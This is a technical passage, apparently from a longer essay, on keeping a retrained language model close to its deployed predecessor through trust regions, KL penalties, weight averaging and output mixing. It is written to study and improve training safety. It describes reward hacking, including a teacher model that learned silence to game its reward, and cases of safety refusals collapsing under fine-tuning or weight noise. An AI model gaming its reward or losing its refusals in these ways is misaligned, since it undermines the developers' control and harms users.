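Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, with A = 0.1, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99. Then α is about 0.00025, so the candidate chooses about one action in 4,000, and about one 100-step run in 40 would contain an action chosen by the candidate. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.0013 at this α, and no gain if α is above about 0.0005. If each run either succeeded or failed, with a success rate near one half, a developer would need about 2.5 million runs of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.0013.

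The simplification comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) and makes little difference here. Kakade and Langford's own bound has 1 − γ(1 − α) in place of one factor of 1 − γ, which would raise the best α to 0.00026. Their rule for choosing α replaces εγ with the maximum reward and gives exactly 0.00025. They also report that their bound is exact in a two-state example, so nobody can improve it much without assuming more about the environment.

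In practice, people ignored the recommended step size. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, calls the method very slow as written and notes that a fixed α such as 0.1 works well. This value is 400 times the step in the example and far larger than the proof covers.

### From a mixing weight to a KL limit

A mixture needs both models at run time, and each further round of training adds another. Schulman and colleagues wanted a single network, so they extended the bound to any new policy. In place of α they put the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any situation, and the constant 2 became 4. Since the square of total variation is never more than KL divergence, KL can take its place:

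gain ≥ estimated gain − C · (largest KL in any situation), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest advantage of any single action. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600. The earlier agent went from beginning 50% of its replies with "Sure" to 75%. For that change, KL(old‖new), the direction this bound uses, is 0.14 nats. The penalty would therefore be about 5,700, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100 if each step earns at most 1.

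Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximises the estimated gain subject to a limit δ on KL. It averages KL over the situations the old policy visits instead of taking the worst case. These changes mean the proof of improvement no longer applies, but TRPO still usually improved the policy on simulated robots and Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a weaker guarantee, that limiting average KL bounds how much worse an update can make the policy. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the worst-case bound also holds with the old and new policies swapped in the KL term.

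Most language-model training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an approximation that needs less computation, or variants such as GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. For each token in the training data, PPO divides the probability under the new policy by the probability under the old one. It then applies a step called clipping, so that once this ratio leaves a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

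PPO is connected to TRPO through total variation, which equals half the average of |ratio − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO therefore checks one random sample of the quantity being averaged, as Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. This check doesn't keep the policy within any fixed distance of the old one. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that clipping defines no formal trust region, whereas a KL penalty defines one implicitly.

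### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

The KL penalty common in chat-model training uses a fixed reference policy. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(new‖reference)

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. If r(y) is the reward for an output y, then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β · KL(new‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on the new policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when the new policy equals π*.

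The optimal policy under the penalty therefore multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose the shopping agent that asks for confirmation before 90% of purchases gets a reward of 1 for buying without asking and 0 for asking.

| β | Purchases without confirmation |
|---|---|
| Very large | 10% (the reference) |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94% |
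| Close to 0 | 100% (the highest reward) |

β works as a dial between the reference and the reward-maximising policy, but its scale depends on the units of the reward, and a small turn can have a large effect. With β = 0.1, an output that scores one point more than its alternatives becomes 22,026 times more likely relative to them. If the reference deletes a database in 0.01% of runs and the reward mistakenly favours deletion by one point, the optimal policy deletes one in 69% of runs. An output that the reference never produces stays at zero for every β, but language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability.

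### Distance from the last step and distance from the deployed model

TRPO and PPO measure change from the policy that produced the latest batch of training data. They keep each step small so that its estimated gain is reliable, but they don't limit the total change over many steps. Suppose each of 200 updates makes the shopping agent 0.4 percentage points less likely to ask before a purchase. Each update moves the policy by less than 0.0001 nats, but together they reduce how often the agent asks from 90% of purchases to 10%, leaving it 1.76 nats from the original policy.

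A penalty with a fixed reference does restrain the total, but only relative to the reference the developer chose. The usual choice is the model as it stood at the start of that phase of training. If the candidate grew out of a newly pretrained model, its reference may have little in common with the deployed predecessor, and a low KL shows only that RL did not move the candidate far from its own starting point. To hold the candidate near the deployed model, the developer has to use that model as the reference. (Resetting the reference after each release brings the problem of the 200 updates back at a larger scale.)

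Qi and colleagues found that even the last training step needs careful definition. One program usually generates the training answers and another computes the updates, and the two can give different probabilities from identical weights. Training collapsed when they measured the limit from probabilities recomputed by the second program, but stayed stable when they used the probabilities from the program that wrote the answers. This result concerns training stability and doesn't measure how far the finished model is from the deployed one.

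### Why the guarantees fail for long outputs

The bounds above weaken quickly as runs get longer. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out the possible error in the estimated gain for an answer of T tokens. By the time the model writes token t, any of the t − 1 earlier tokens may have changed the text it is continuing, so the possible error at that token grows with t. Adding these errors over the whole answer gives

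error ≤ T(T − 1) · δ

where δ is the largest KL at any token. With 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 1,677 for a reward that runs from 0 to 1. For the error to stay below 1, δ would have to be about 0.00000006. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens in a run would have a bound of about a million at the original δ.

Li and colleagues derived tighter bounds, some of which also use the divergence between whole answers. In their example, the best bound is 4.1, which is 409 times smaller than the classical bound but still four times the full range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. Halving both distances it depends on would reduce it to about 1.

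Li and colleagues' training method, trust region masking, discards a whole answer from an update if any token in it exceeds the KL limit. They argue that ignoring only that token leaves the two policies as far apart as before. But the tighter bounds apply only if the limit holds in every context the model could reach, and in that case masking discards nothing. They therefore describe masking as a way to check that condition and remove destructive updates. Masking also rejects long answers more often, because they have more tokens that might exceed the limit.

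In experiments on competition mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, masking kept training stable, while PPO clipping made it less stable. The limit on the worst token was 0.05 nats, 500 times looser than in the worked example, so the theory doesn't explain why masking worked. Two even looser limits, one on the worst token and one on the average, worked only when used together.

PPO clips a token that rises from 0.01% to 1% because the ratio of its new probability to its old one is 100, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. But it allows a fall from 99% to 80%, a ratio of 0.81, although 19 points have moved. Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, instead estimates the total variation or KL at each token, and blocks updates that would move the new policy further from the old one once that estimate is too large.

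The test of DPPO used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already sometimes solve, so stable training should bring accuracy close to 100%. DPPO nearly reached 100%, while methods without a trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate. At most 0.5% of updates caused most of the instability. These updates cut the probability of a token in a wrong answer by more than 50 percentage points, and blocking only them was enough to stabilise training.

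This improvement is also a safety risk. The token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1% could be the one that deletes a customer's database. PPO would slow that rise, but at 20% per update the token would still reach 1% in 26 updates. DPPO could allow the change in one step, because one percentage point is well within the total variation limit of 0.15 that later experiments used for DPPO.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the DPPO paper, introduced a method called CPPO. It sets a tighter limit for early tokens because everything that follows depends on them, then loosens the limit steadily until it is 25% higher at the end of an answer. CPPO also keeps a running average of the change so far and allows less change at the next token when that average gets too high. The table gives the average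 percentage of correct answers on three years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models are from the Qwen3 family, and "base" models have had no training after pretraining.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (clipping) | 27.91 | 8.89 | 23.96 | 38.19 |
| Masking by worst token | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| Masking by average | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
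| DPPO | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| CPPO | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

CPPO came first on all four models, and its largest lead over DPPO was on the largest model, which also wrote the longest answers. Results got worse when Mao and colleagues shuffled the limits among positions, so the order of the limits matters. I would treat the smaller gaps with some caution, because each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the same tests that the table reports. Masking by the worst token, which had stabilised training for Li and colleagues, did worse than plain clipping on two of the models.

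All three methods aim to make training better and steadier, and their main tests were of reasoning, mostly in mathematics. In the theory, late tokens matter less because fewer tokens follow them, so the limits can be looser at the end of a run. That may be the wrong choice for an agent, since its last tool call may be the one that sends a payment.

### Whether KL predicts forgetting

Developers also limit KL to preserve the abilities a model already has. Training on a new task often damages performance on old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicts the amount of forgetting. If so, a developer could predict forgetting without data from the old tasks.

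Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either RL or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, fine-tuning had damaged the model's old abilities but RL had left them nearly intact, even without a KL penalty. They attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. RL reinforces answers that the model already gives with some probability, while fine-tuning may pull it towards answers it would hardly ever give.

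KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives 96%, but that figure comes from a small image classifier that Shenfeld and colleagues used as a test case. With the classifier, they could also work out which correct labels required the smallest KL, and fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the KL deliberately and forgetting changed with it.

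*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. RL again had lower KL and less forgetting than fine-tuning, but the correlation between the two measures across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. In some comparisons, the model with the larger KL had forgotten less. The studies may differ partly because of measurement, since *Retaining by Doing* estimated KL from only 100 examples and Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve. Both studies support using RL rather than fine-tuning on outside examples to preserve old abilities, but on the second study's figures, a low KL is too weak a sign to replace rerunning the old tests.

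### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty is also meant to prevent reward hacking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that it can fail completely. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how often the reference policy produces outputs with extreme errors. The error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

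They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, such a policy can earn a very high reward without having a higher true value than the reference policy.

An example shows how. Suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². Now make rewards above t = 1,000 occur in 1% of outputs and leave the rest alone. The average reward rises by about 20, at a cost of 0.08 nats. If the policy aims for rewards above a million in 0.001% of outputs, the average rises by the same amount and the cost falls to 0.00015 nats. With a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, raising the average by 20 standard deviations would take at least 200 nats. (Chi-squared divergence would be about 100 in both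 heavy-tailed cases, so a limit on it could catch what KL misses.)

If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the true value of the optimal policy arbitrarily high. The effect of weakening the penalty therefore depends on which kind of error real reward models have.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of token sequences. The rewards looked light-tailed, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for sequences that the larger model overrated found only extremely improbable text with modest rewards. A chat model that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward, but its KL divergence from the original model would increase by 13 nats.

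These results make the extreme failure unlikely for those two models but don't establish that the penalty is safe. The reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably are not independent. The alarming theorem shows only that bad policies exist within the limit, but training may not find them. A developer can also rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward.

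### Amplifying what the reference barely does

A capped reward does not prevent every failure. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a reward between 0 and 1 and a strict KL limit, and it still learned strange behaviour. The model played a teacher talking to a student and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The open-weight model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference. The KL limit was either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

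The teacher learned to say nothing. When the student also said nothing, its empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, which was safer than risking a negative reply. Silence was unlikely at first, so it used up much of the KL budget. After a few empty turns, though, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. A separate model compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher's better 85% of the time against the teacher trained with a 10-nat budget, and 89% of the time against the one trained with a 20-nat budget.

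In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the average KL per token was lower, but the teacher was silent at least as often. Developers should therefore limit the total KL over a run, since the average per token can be low even when the model switches to different behavior early on.

Cohen and colleagues explain the result by the difference between a trusted policy and a model that imitates it. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviours that the people it learned from would never choose, so it gives those behaviours some probability, which RL can increase. They prove that once something simple but unprecedented happens, a policy can get near-maximal reward with only a modest KL divergence from an idealised imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. The theorem applies to an imitator that nobody can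 build, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment supports only parts of the argument.

A developer who uses the deployed predecessor as the reference avoids part of this problem, because the reference is the trusted policy rather than an imitation of it. But even 10,000 runs without a serious failure are consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, and a KL divergence of 8.1 nats is enough for the new model to fail this way on every run. To guarantee that the rate stays below 1%, the developer would have to limit KL to about 0.025 nats over the whole run, or 0.00005 nats per token in a 500-token run.

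Replacing KL with total variation would make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even if the reference is perfect. They suggest instead changing the reference to one that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted policy, and gives the remaining probability to asking a person for help. If the trusted policy itself is among the plausible models, staying close to this cautious reference keeps the new policy close to the trusted one. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such a reference for a language model.

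## Averaging the weights of the old and new models

After training has finished, a developer can still pull the candidate back towards its predecessor by averaging the two models' weights. If θ_old and θ_new are the two sets of weights, the blend is

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · θ_new

A weight of 0.40 in the predecessor and 0.60 in the candidate becomes 0.45 in the blend when α, the candidate's share, is 0.25. The developer makes blends at several values of α, tests each one and picks the best. Blending needs no further training, and the blend takes no more compute to run than either original model.

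### When the average of two models still works

Averaging two models' weights doesn't necessarily average their behaviour, and can remove behaviour that both models share. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. The first neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second does the same with y, and the network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. Swapping the neurons, along with their connections, gives another network that computes the same function. But if the two networks' weights are averaged, each neuron receives (x + y)/2 and its connection to the output has weight (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

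Researchers measure this kind of failure with the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as

barrier = max over α of L(θ(α)) − ½ · (L(θ_old) + L(θ_new))

L is the loss, the error that training reduces. The definition assumes that the two parent models have about the same loss. If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected, meaning that no blend on the straight line between them has a much higher loss than they do.

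Networks trained separately usually have a high barrier between them, partly because their neurons end up in different orders. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) measured this effect in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks were about 97% accurate, but accuracy fell by as much as 25 points along the line between two of them. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's reduced the drop to 2 points.

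Models that share the early part of their training often have a low barrier without any matching, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026). Fine-tuned language models usually share all but the last stage of their training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives this shared training and the models' large size as reasons to expect averaging to work, but warns that neither guarantees a safe merge.

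Averaging is therefore worth trying if the candidate is a further-trained version of the predecessor, or if both were trained from the same pretrained model. If the two were pretrained separately, the developer would first have to match their neurons. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests ways to do this for language models, but only for pairs with identical architectures. If the architectures differ, the weights don't pair up, so the formula can't be applied. A new tokenizer (the rule that splits text into tokens) causes a subtler problem, because the same row of weights may represent "refund" in one model and "Tuesday" in the other.

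### Averaging compared with limits on training

WiSE-FT (Wortsman et al., 2021) averages the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version to keep the model accurate on inputs unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Rewarded soups (2023) averages the weights of copies of one model, each trained on a different reward, so that developers can adjust the balance between the rewards after training.

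Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, asked whether averaging could also reduce the forgetting that RLHF causes. They began with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model they had already trained to follow instructions. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 replies to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the replies with the highest reward. As the reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension fell.

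They then averaged the models from before and after RLHF at different values of α. They compared the results with stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. Averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all of these. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF, using up to four times as much as the RLHF data, beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation.

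To compare averaging with KL penalties, Lin and colleagues switched to PPO and tried penalty strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging again gave a much better trade-off. This evidence is limited, since it covers three strengths on one small model, and training collapsed with penalties below 0.05. Averaging is also easier to tune, because each new penalty strength requires another training run, while a developer can try many values of α with one finished candidate.

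Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified classifier. Suppose each parent relies on n features of its input, any of which may fail, and the parents share m of them. If their tasks are similar, the average is as accurate as a single model with 2n²/(n + m) features. If the parents have 100 features each and none in common, their average matches a model with 200, while averaging parents with identical features gains nothing. If the tasks are unrelated, averaging doesn't help either parent.

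The early layers of a network handle basic features that most tasks share, so this theory predicts larger gains from averaging those layers. Averaging only the first third of the layers did improve both the reward and the old abilities. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each third its own α. On Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

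A blend can thus be better than the finished candidate, and sometimes better than both parents. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. For the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, the best blends beat both parents on MMLU-Pro, scoring over 4 points higher than the instruction-tuned one. The best α was around 0.4 to 0.5. Blending also reduced overconfidence. Instruction tuning had raised the models' average confidence on a set of hard science questions from about 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

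### Behaviour can change suddenly along the line

A blend can also be worse than both of the models it combines. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to answer directly (α = 0) and one trained to reason at length first (α = 1). They tested the blends on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), following precise instructions (IFEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The scores are percentages averaged over repeated attempts.

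| α | Maths score | Tokens per maths answer | Maths answers with explicit reasoning | Instruction score | Tokens per instruction answer | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 15,097 | 0% | 83.5 | 1,174 | 41.3 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 16,794 | 0% | 79.7 | 4,933 | 48.9 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 12,448 | 1.4% | 70.2 | 6,492 | 61.3 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 59.6% | 68.8 | 2,932 | 64.5 |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 100% | 85.9 | 1,445 | 66.2 |
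| 0.8 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 99.9% | 86.9 | 1,556 | 66.2 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 22,813 | 99.9% | 86.6 | 2,091 | 65.8 |

Wu and colleagues divide the line into three stages. From α = 0 to 0.4, the blend almost never reasons explicitly, though its answers to instructions and science questions get much longer. From 0.4 to 0.6, it goes from almost never reasoning explicitly to always doing so. Above 0.6, maths answers keep getting longer, but the instruction and science scores hardly change. The maths score rises until 0.8, where the blend does as well as the reasoning model while using 23% fewer tokens.

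The instruction score at α = 0.5 was 68.8, nearly 15 points below the worse parent. It would have been about 85 if behaviour changed in proportion to α. Wu and colleagues attribute the early part of the drop to instructions that limit the length of the answer. At α = 0.4, answers were more than three times as long as those of the parent that gave longer answers. Most of the blend's failures at 0.5 came from inconsistency, since it satisfied 93% of the prompts at least once in eight attempts. About 70% of its answers contained explicit reasoning.

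A sparse sweep could have missed this. At α = 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, the instruction scores are 83.5, 79.7, 86.9 and 86.6, which looks like a small dip followed by an improvement.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) argues that blends of direct and reasoning models are well behaved because of linear mode connectivity, which means that loss stays low along the straight line between the two models' weights. But loss is an average over many texts, so it can stay low along the whole line while one skill gets much worse.

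The stages also occur at different values of α in different models. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 changed to explicit reasoning between α = 0.5 and 0.8. At α = 0.6, the smaller model had finished changing while the larger one had barely begun, so a developer can't assume that an α that worked for one update will work for the next.

Blending fewer layers doesn't always change a model less. When Wu and colleagues applied α = 0.8 to only the first third of the layers, the maths score fell to 42.5, below the scores of both original models, and the average answer grew to 32,151 tokens. Lin and colleagues had found gains from averaging the same part of a different model.

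### The safety basin

How often a model refuses harmful requests can also change abruptly as its weights change. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random noise to the weights of four open chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They scaled the noise to each layer, so a step of 0.1 meant noise a tenth as large as the layer's weights. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and counted the replies that contained no refusal phrase.

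Adding small amounts of noise to the weights left the models about as safe as before. Past a certain point, safety collapsed almost at once, although the models still wrote fluently. Peng and colleagues named the safe region around the original weights the "safety basin". Scores on mathematics, history and policy questions instead fell gradually from the start. A developer who watches only ordinary benchmarks could therefore see a mild decline and miss the loss of safety.

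Peng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could move a model out of its basin. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests, up from 0.2%.

Tests with random noise may overstate how far an actual update can safely move the weights. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the basin is wide along the line from an unaligned model to its aligned version and narrow in the directions that harmful training takes. They therefore penalized movement away from that line during training. For Llama 2, with up to 20% harmful examples in the training data, the penalty reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1% without lowering accuracy on the new task.

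Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models that affected safety alone, and found none. The directions in which alignment had most changed the models amplified the effects of useful and harmful training alike. Removing those directions from an update that included harmful data made the model safer, but reduced its mathematical ability by a similar amount. The penalty in *AsFT* may still limit the damage, since it doesn't need to isolate safety to do so. But a developer can't assume that staying within supposedly safe directions makes an update harmless.

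The basin also shrinks when developers train on harmless data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from an ordinary instruction-following set. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded and the safety margin. The margin is 100 minus that success rate, averaged over models with random noise added to their weights.

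| Model | Successful harmful requests, before | After | Safety margin, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 12.7% | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 9.8% | 67.7 | 52.8 |

The examples with the strongest effect on the weights did the most harm, and choosing examples with a moderate effect kept the success rates to 5.8% and 4.9%. So when a developer updates a model repeatedly, a change of weights that was safe in one update may be too large in the next.

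### What a limit on weight change proves

The existence of a basin suggests a guarantee, namely that a model whose weights barely move should stay safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, worked out what such an argument requires. Let R(θ) be the share of harmful requests that the model with weights θ answers unsafely. Assume that R changes by at most K for each unit of distance in the weights. For a blend, the distance from the predecessor is α times the distance between the parents, so

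|R(θ(α)) − R(θ_old)| ≤ α · K · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖

Halving α halves the most that safety can change, but nobody knows K. Latif and colleagues did not estimate it, and they note that it can be large. If the model always picks its most probable token, there may be no finite K, because a tiny change in the weights can then make it pick a different token.

A basin with steep sides makes K large. Suppose the unsafe rate jumps from 2% to 90% between α = 0.50 and α = 0.51. Then K · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖ must be at least 88, so the bound can rule out a change of one percentage point only for α below about 0.0001. The bound can't show that blends up to 0.50 are safe, even if they all are.

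Even with a known K, the bound limits improvement as much as deterioration. Latif and colleagues call it a statement about closeness, "not a safety certificate". Their starting model, VibeThinker-3B, produced unsafe output in 15.4% of responses to harmful test requests, so a guarantee that the model would not change would have preserved that rate. Tests showed that their training method, which holds the weights near the start, reduced the rate to 9.9%.

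### Choosing and testing a blend

The chosen blend needs its own safety tests, because test results for the old and new models don't show how it will behave. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of the original models had. Hu and colleagues also call for thorough safety tests of any blend that scores well on accuracy. When they varied the mix, toxicity rose as the blend moved closer to the pretrained model, although no blend was less safe than the pretrained model.

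A sensible sweep starts with steps of about 0.1 in α and tracks several kinds of behaviour, such as refusals, answer length and tool calls. Where any of them changes sharply between two neighbouring values, the developer tests the midpoint and repeats. Four halvings narrow a gap of 0.1 to less than 0.01. Halving only refines changes that the first pass revealed, so the developer should also test values just above and below the chosen α. If safety drops sharply at 0.5, a blend at 0.3 is a better choice than one at 0.49, since later fine-tuning could make the second unsafe.

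Prompts and settings have to stay fixed during the sweep. Peng and colleagues twice ran their sweep from the pretrained Llama 2 to its chat version, once with the chat model's prompt format and once without it. The pretrained model looked safer with the format, partly because it repeated the system prompt and the test counted that as a refusal.

Developers also need a rule for choosing α. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), researchers blended models they had trained to resist attacks with the originals. They used the largest α, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within 5 points of the original model's. This gave values from 0.2 to 0.5 for five models. The rule protects only one ability, so a developer updating an agent would also need limits on serious failures.

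Picking the best of many blends by test score makes the winner look better than it is. If 20 blends are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The developer should therefore retest the winner on new questions. Tests for rare failures need too many runs to repeat at every α. Detecting a large rise in database deletions takes roughly 800 runs per blend, so testing 20 blends would take 16,000. The developer can reduce this number by narrowing the choice with quick tests, then running the long ones only on the finalist and blends with nearby values of α.

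## Combining the two models while they run

A program can keep both models loaded and combine their outputs at every step by a known rule. The blend's probabilities for that step then follow directly from the two models' own, whereas after averaging weights, a developer has to measure how the blend behaves. Combining outputs requires memory for two models and often the computation for both.

### Tokens, actions and conversations

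The program can mix the models at every token, choose one to write each action (a message or a tool call), or choose one for the entire conversation. With α = 5%, the candidate has a 5% share of the tokens, actions or conversations.

Mixing the two models within an action, by action, or by conversation leads to different runs. Suppose an agent is freeing disk space. The predecessor would delete a temporary folder, and the candidate would first list the files in the customer's folder. A blend that takes the command from the predecessor and the folder name from the candidate deletes the customer's folder. Mixing by action prevents this because one model writes the whole command. However, one model's action can still follow the other's. Mixing by conversation produces only runs that one of the models could have produced alone.

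Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) state in *Interpolated Policy Distillation* that, at each token, the total variation distance between the blend and one of the models is exactly proportional to the other model's share. These differences accumulate across tokens, so even a small share can lead to a very different output.

Mixing by token also requires a shared tokenizer and access to both models' token probabilities, while mixing by action or conversation requires only their outputs.

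### Two ways to mix tokens

The arithmetic mixture averages the two models' probabilities for each token v:

m(v) = (1 − α) · p_old(v) + α · p_new(v)

The geometric mixture averages their log-probabilities, which amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities:

g(v) = p_old(v)^(1−α) · p_new(v)^α / Z

Z makes the results add up to 1. Suppose an agent is deciding what to do with an old file, and its next token is "keep", "archive" or "delete".

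| Token | Old | New | Arithmetic, α = 0.5 | Geometric, α = 0.5 | Arithmetic, α = 0.1 | Geometric, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 50% | 50% | 50% | 91.8% | 50% | 64.9% |
| archive | 49.9% | 0.1% | 25% | 4.1% | 44.9% | 34.8% |
| delete | 0.1% | 49.9% | 25% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

With equal shares, the geometric mixture nearly always keeps the file, because each of the other tokens has a very low probability under one of the models. At α = 0.1, the arithmetic mixture deletes the file about 21 times as often as the geometric one. A cautious developer may find the geometric mixture attractive for this reason, but it suppresses improvements in the same way. If the third token were "verify", a safety check that only the candidate had learned, the geometric mixture would almost never run it.

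### Changing the KL penalty after training

The geometric mixture is closely related to the KL penalty used in training, whose best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β) for reward r and penalty strength β. Mixing that policy with its reference gives

π_ref^(1−α) · (π_ref · exp(r/β))^α = π_ref · exp(αr/β)

apart from the normalising constant. This is the best policy for a penalty of β/α, so α = 0.5 has the same effect as training again with twice the penalty. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used this result to try out many penalty strengths with a single trained model. For each token, their program takes the two models' logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities), averages them with weights 1 − α and α, and turns the result into probabilities.

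The equation holds for whole replies, and the token-by-token version only approximates it. The exact mixture makes a token less likely if the models would disagree about what comes after it, but the token-by-token version does not account for this. Still, in tests on summaries, made-up facts and dialogue, the approximation behaved much like models that Liu and colleagues had retrained at the corresponding penalty. They suggest using the approximation to find a promising penalty and then retraining once. If the developer did not train the candidate from the predecessor with a KL penalty, the mixture still works as a sampling rule but does not correspond to any retraining.

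An intermediate blend can keep some of the reference model's faults. In one example, the reference model gave instructions when asked how to make a fake credit card, and the candidate advised against it. At α = 1/6, the blend's output included a statement that it did not condone crime but still gave a general overview. Values of α above 1 push the output beyond the candidate's, and at α = 10 the text started to lose coherence.

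Mixing logits requires running both models, which roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the models' weights avoids this, but it performed worse in Liu and colleagues' tests. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also avoids it, by training a single model to match the mixture's probabilities.

### Drawing exactly from an arithmetic mixture

The simplest way to sample from an arithmetic mixture is to pick a model at random for each token, choosing the candidate with probability α. This is slow if the candidate is large and has to process the text token by token. Shi and colleagues speed it up with a form of speculative sampling, in which one model drafts several tokens and the other checks them in a single pass.

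Suppose the predecessor writes the draft. Let p(v) be its probability for a drafted token v and q(v) the candidate's. The program accepts the token with probability

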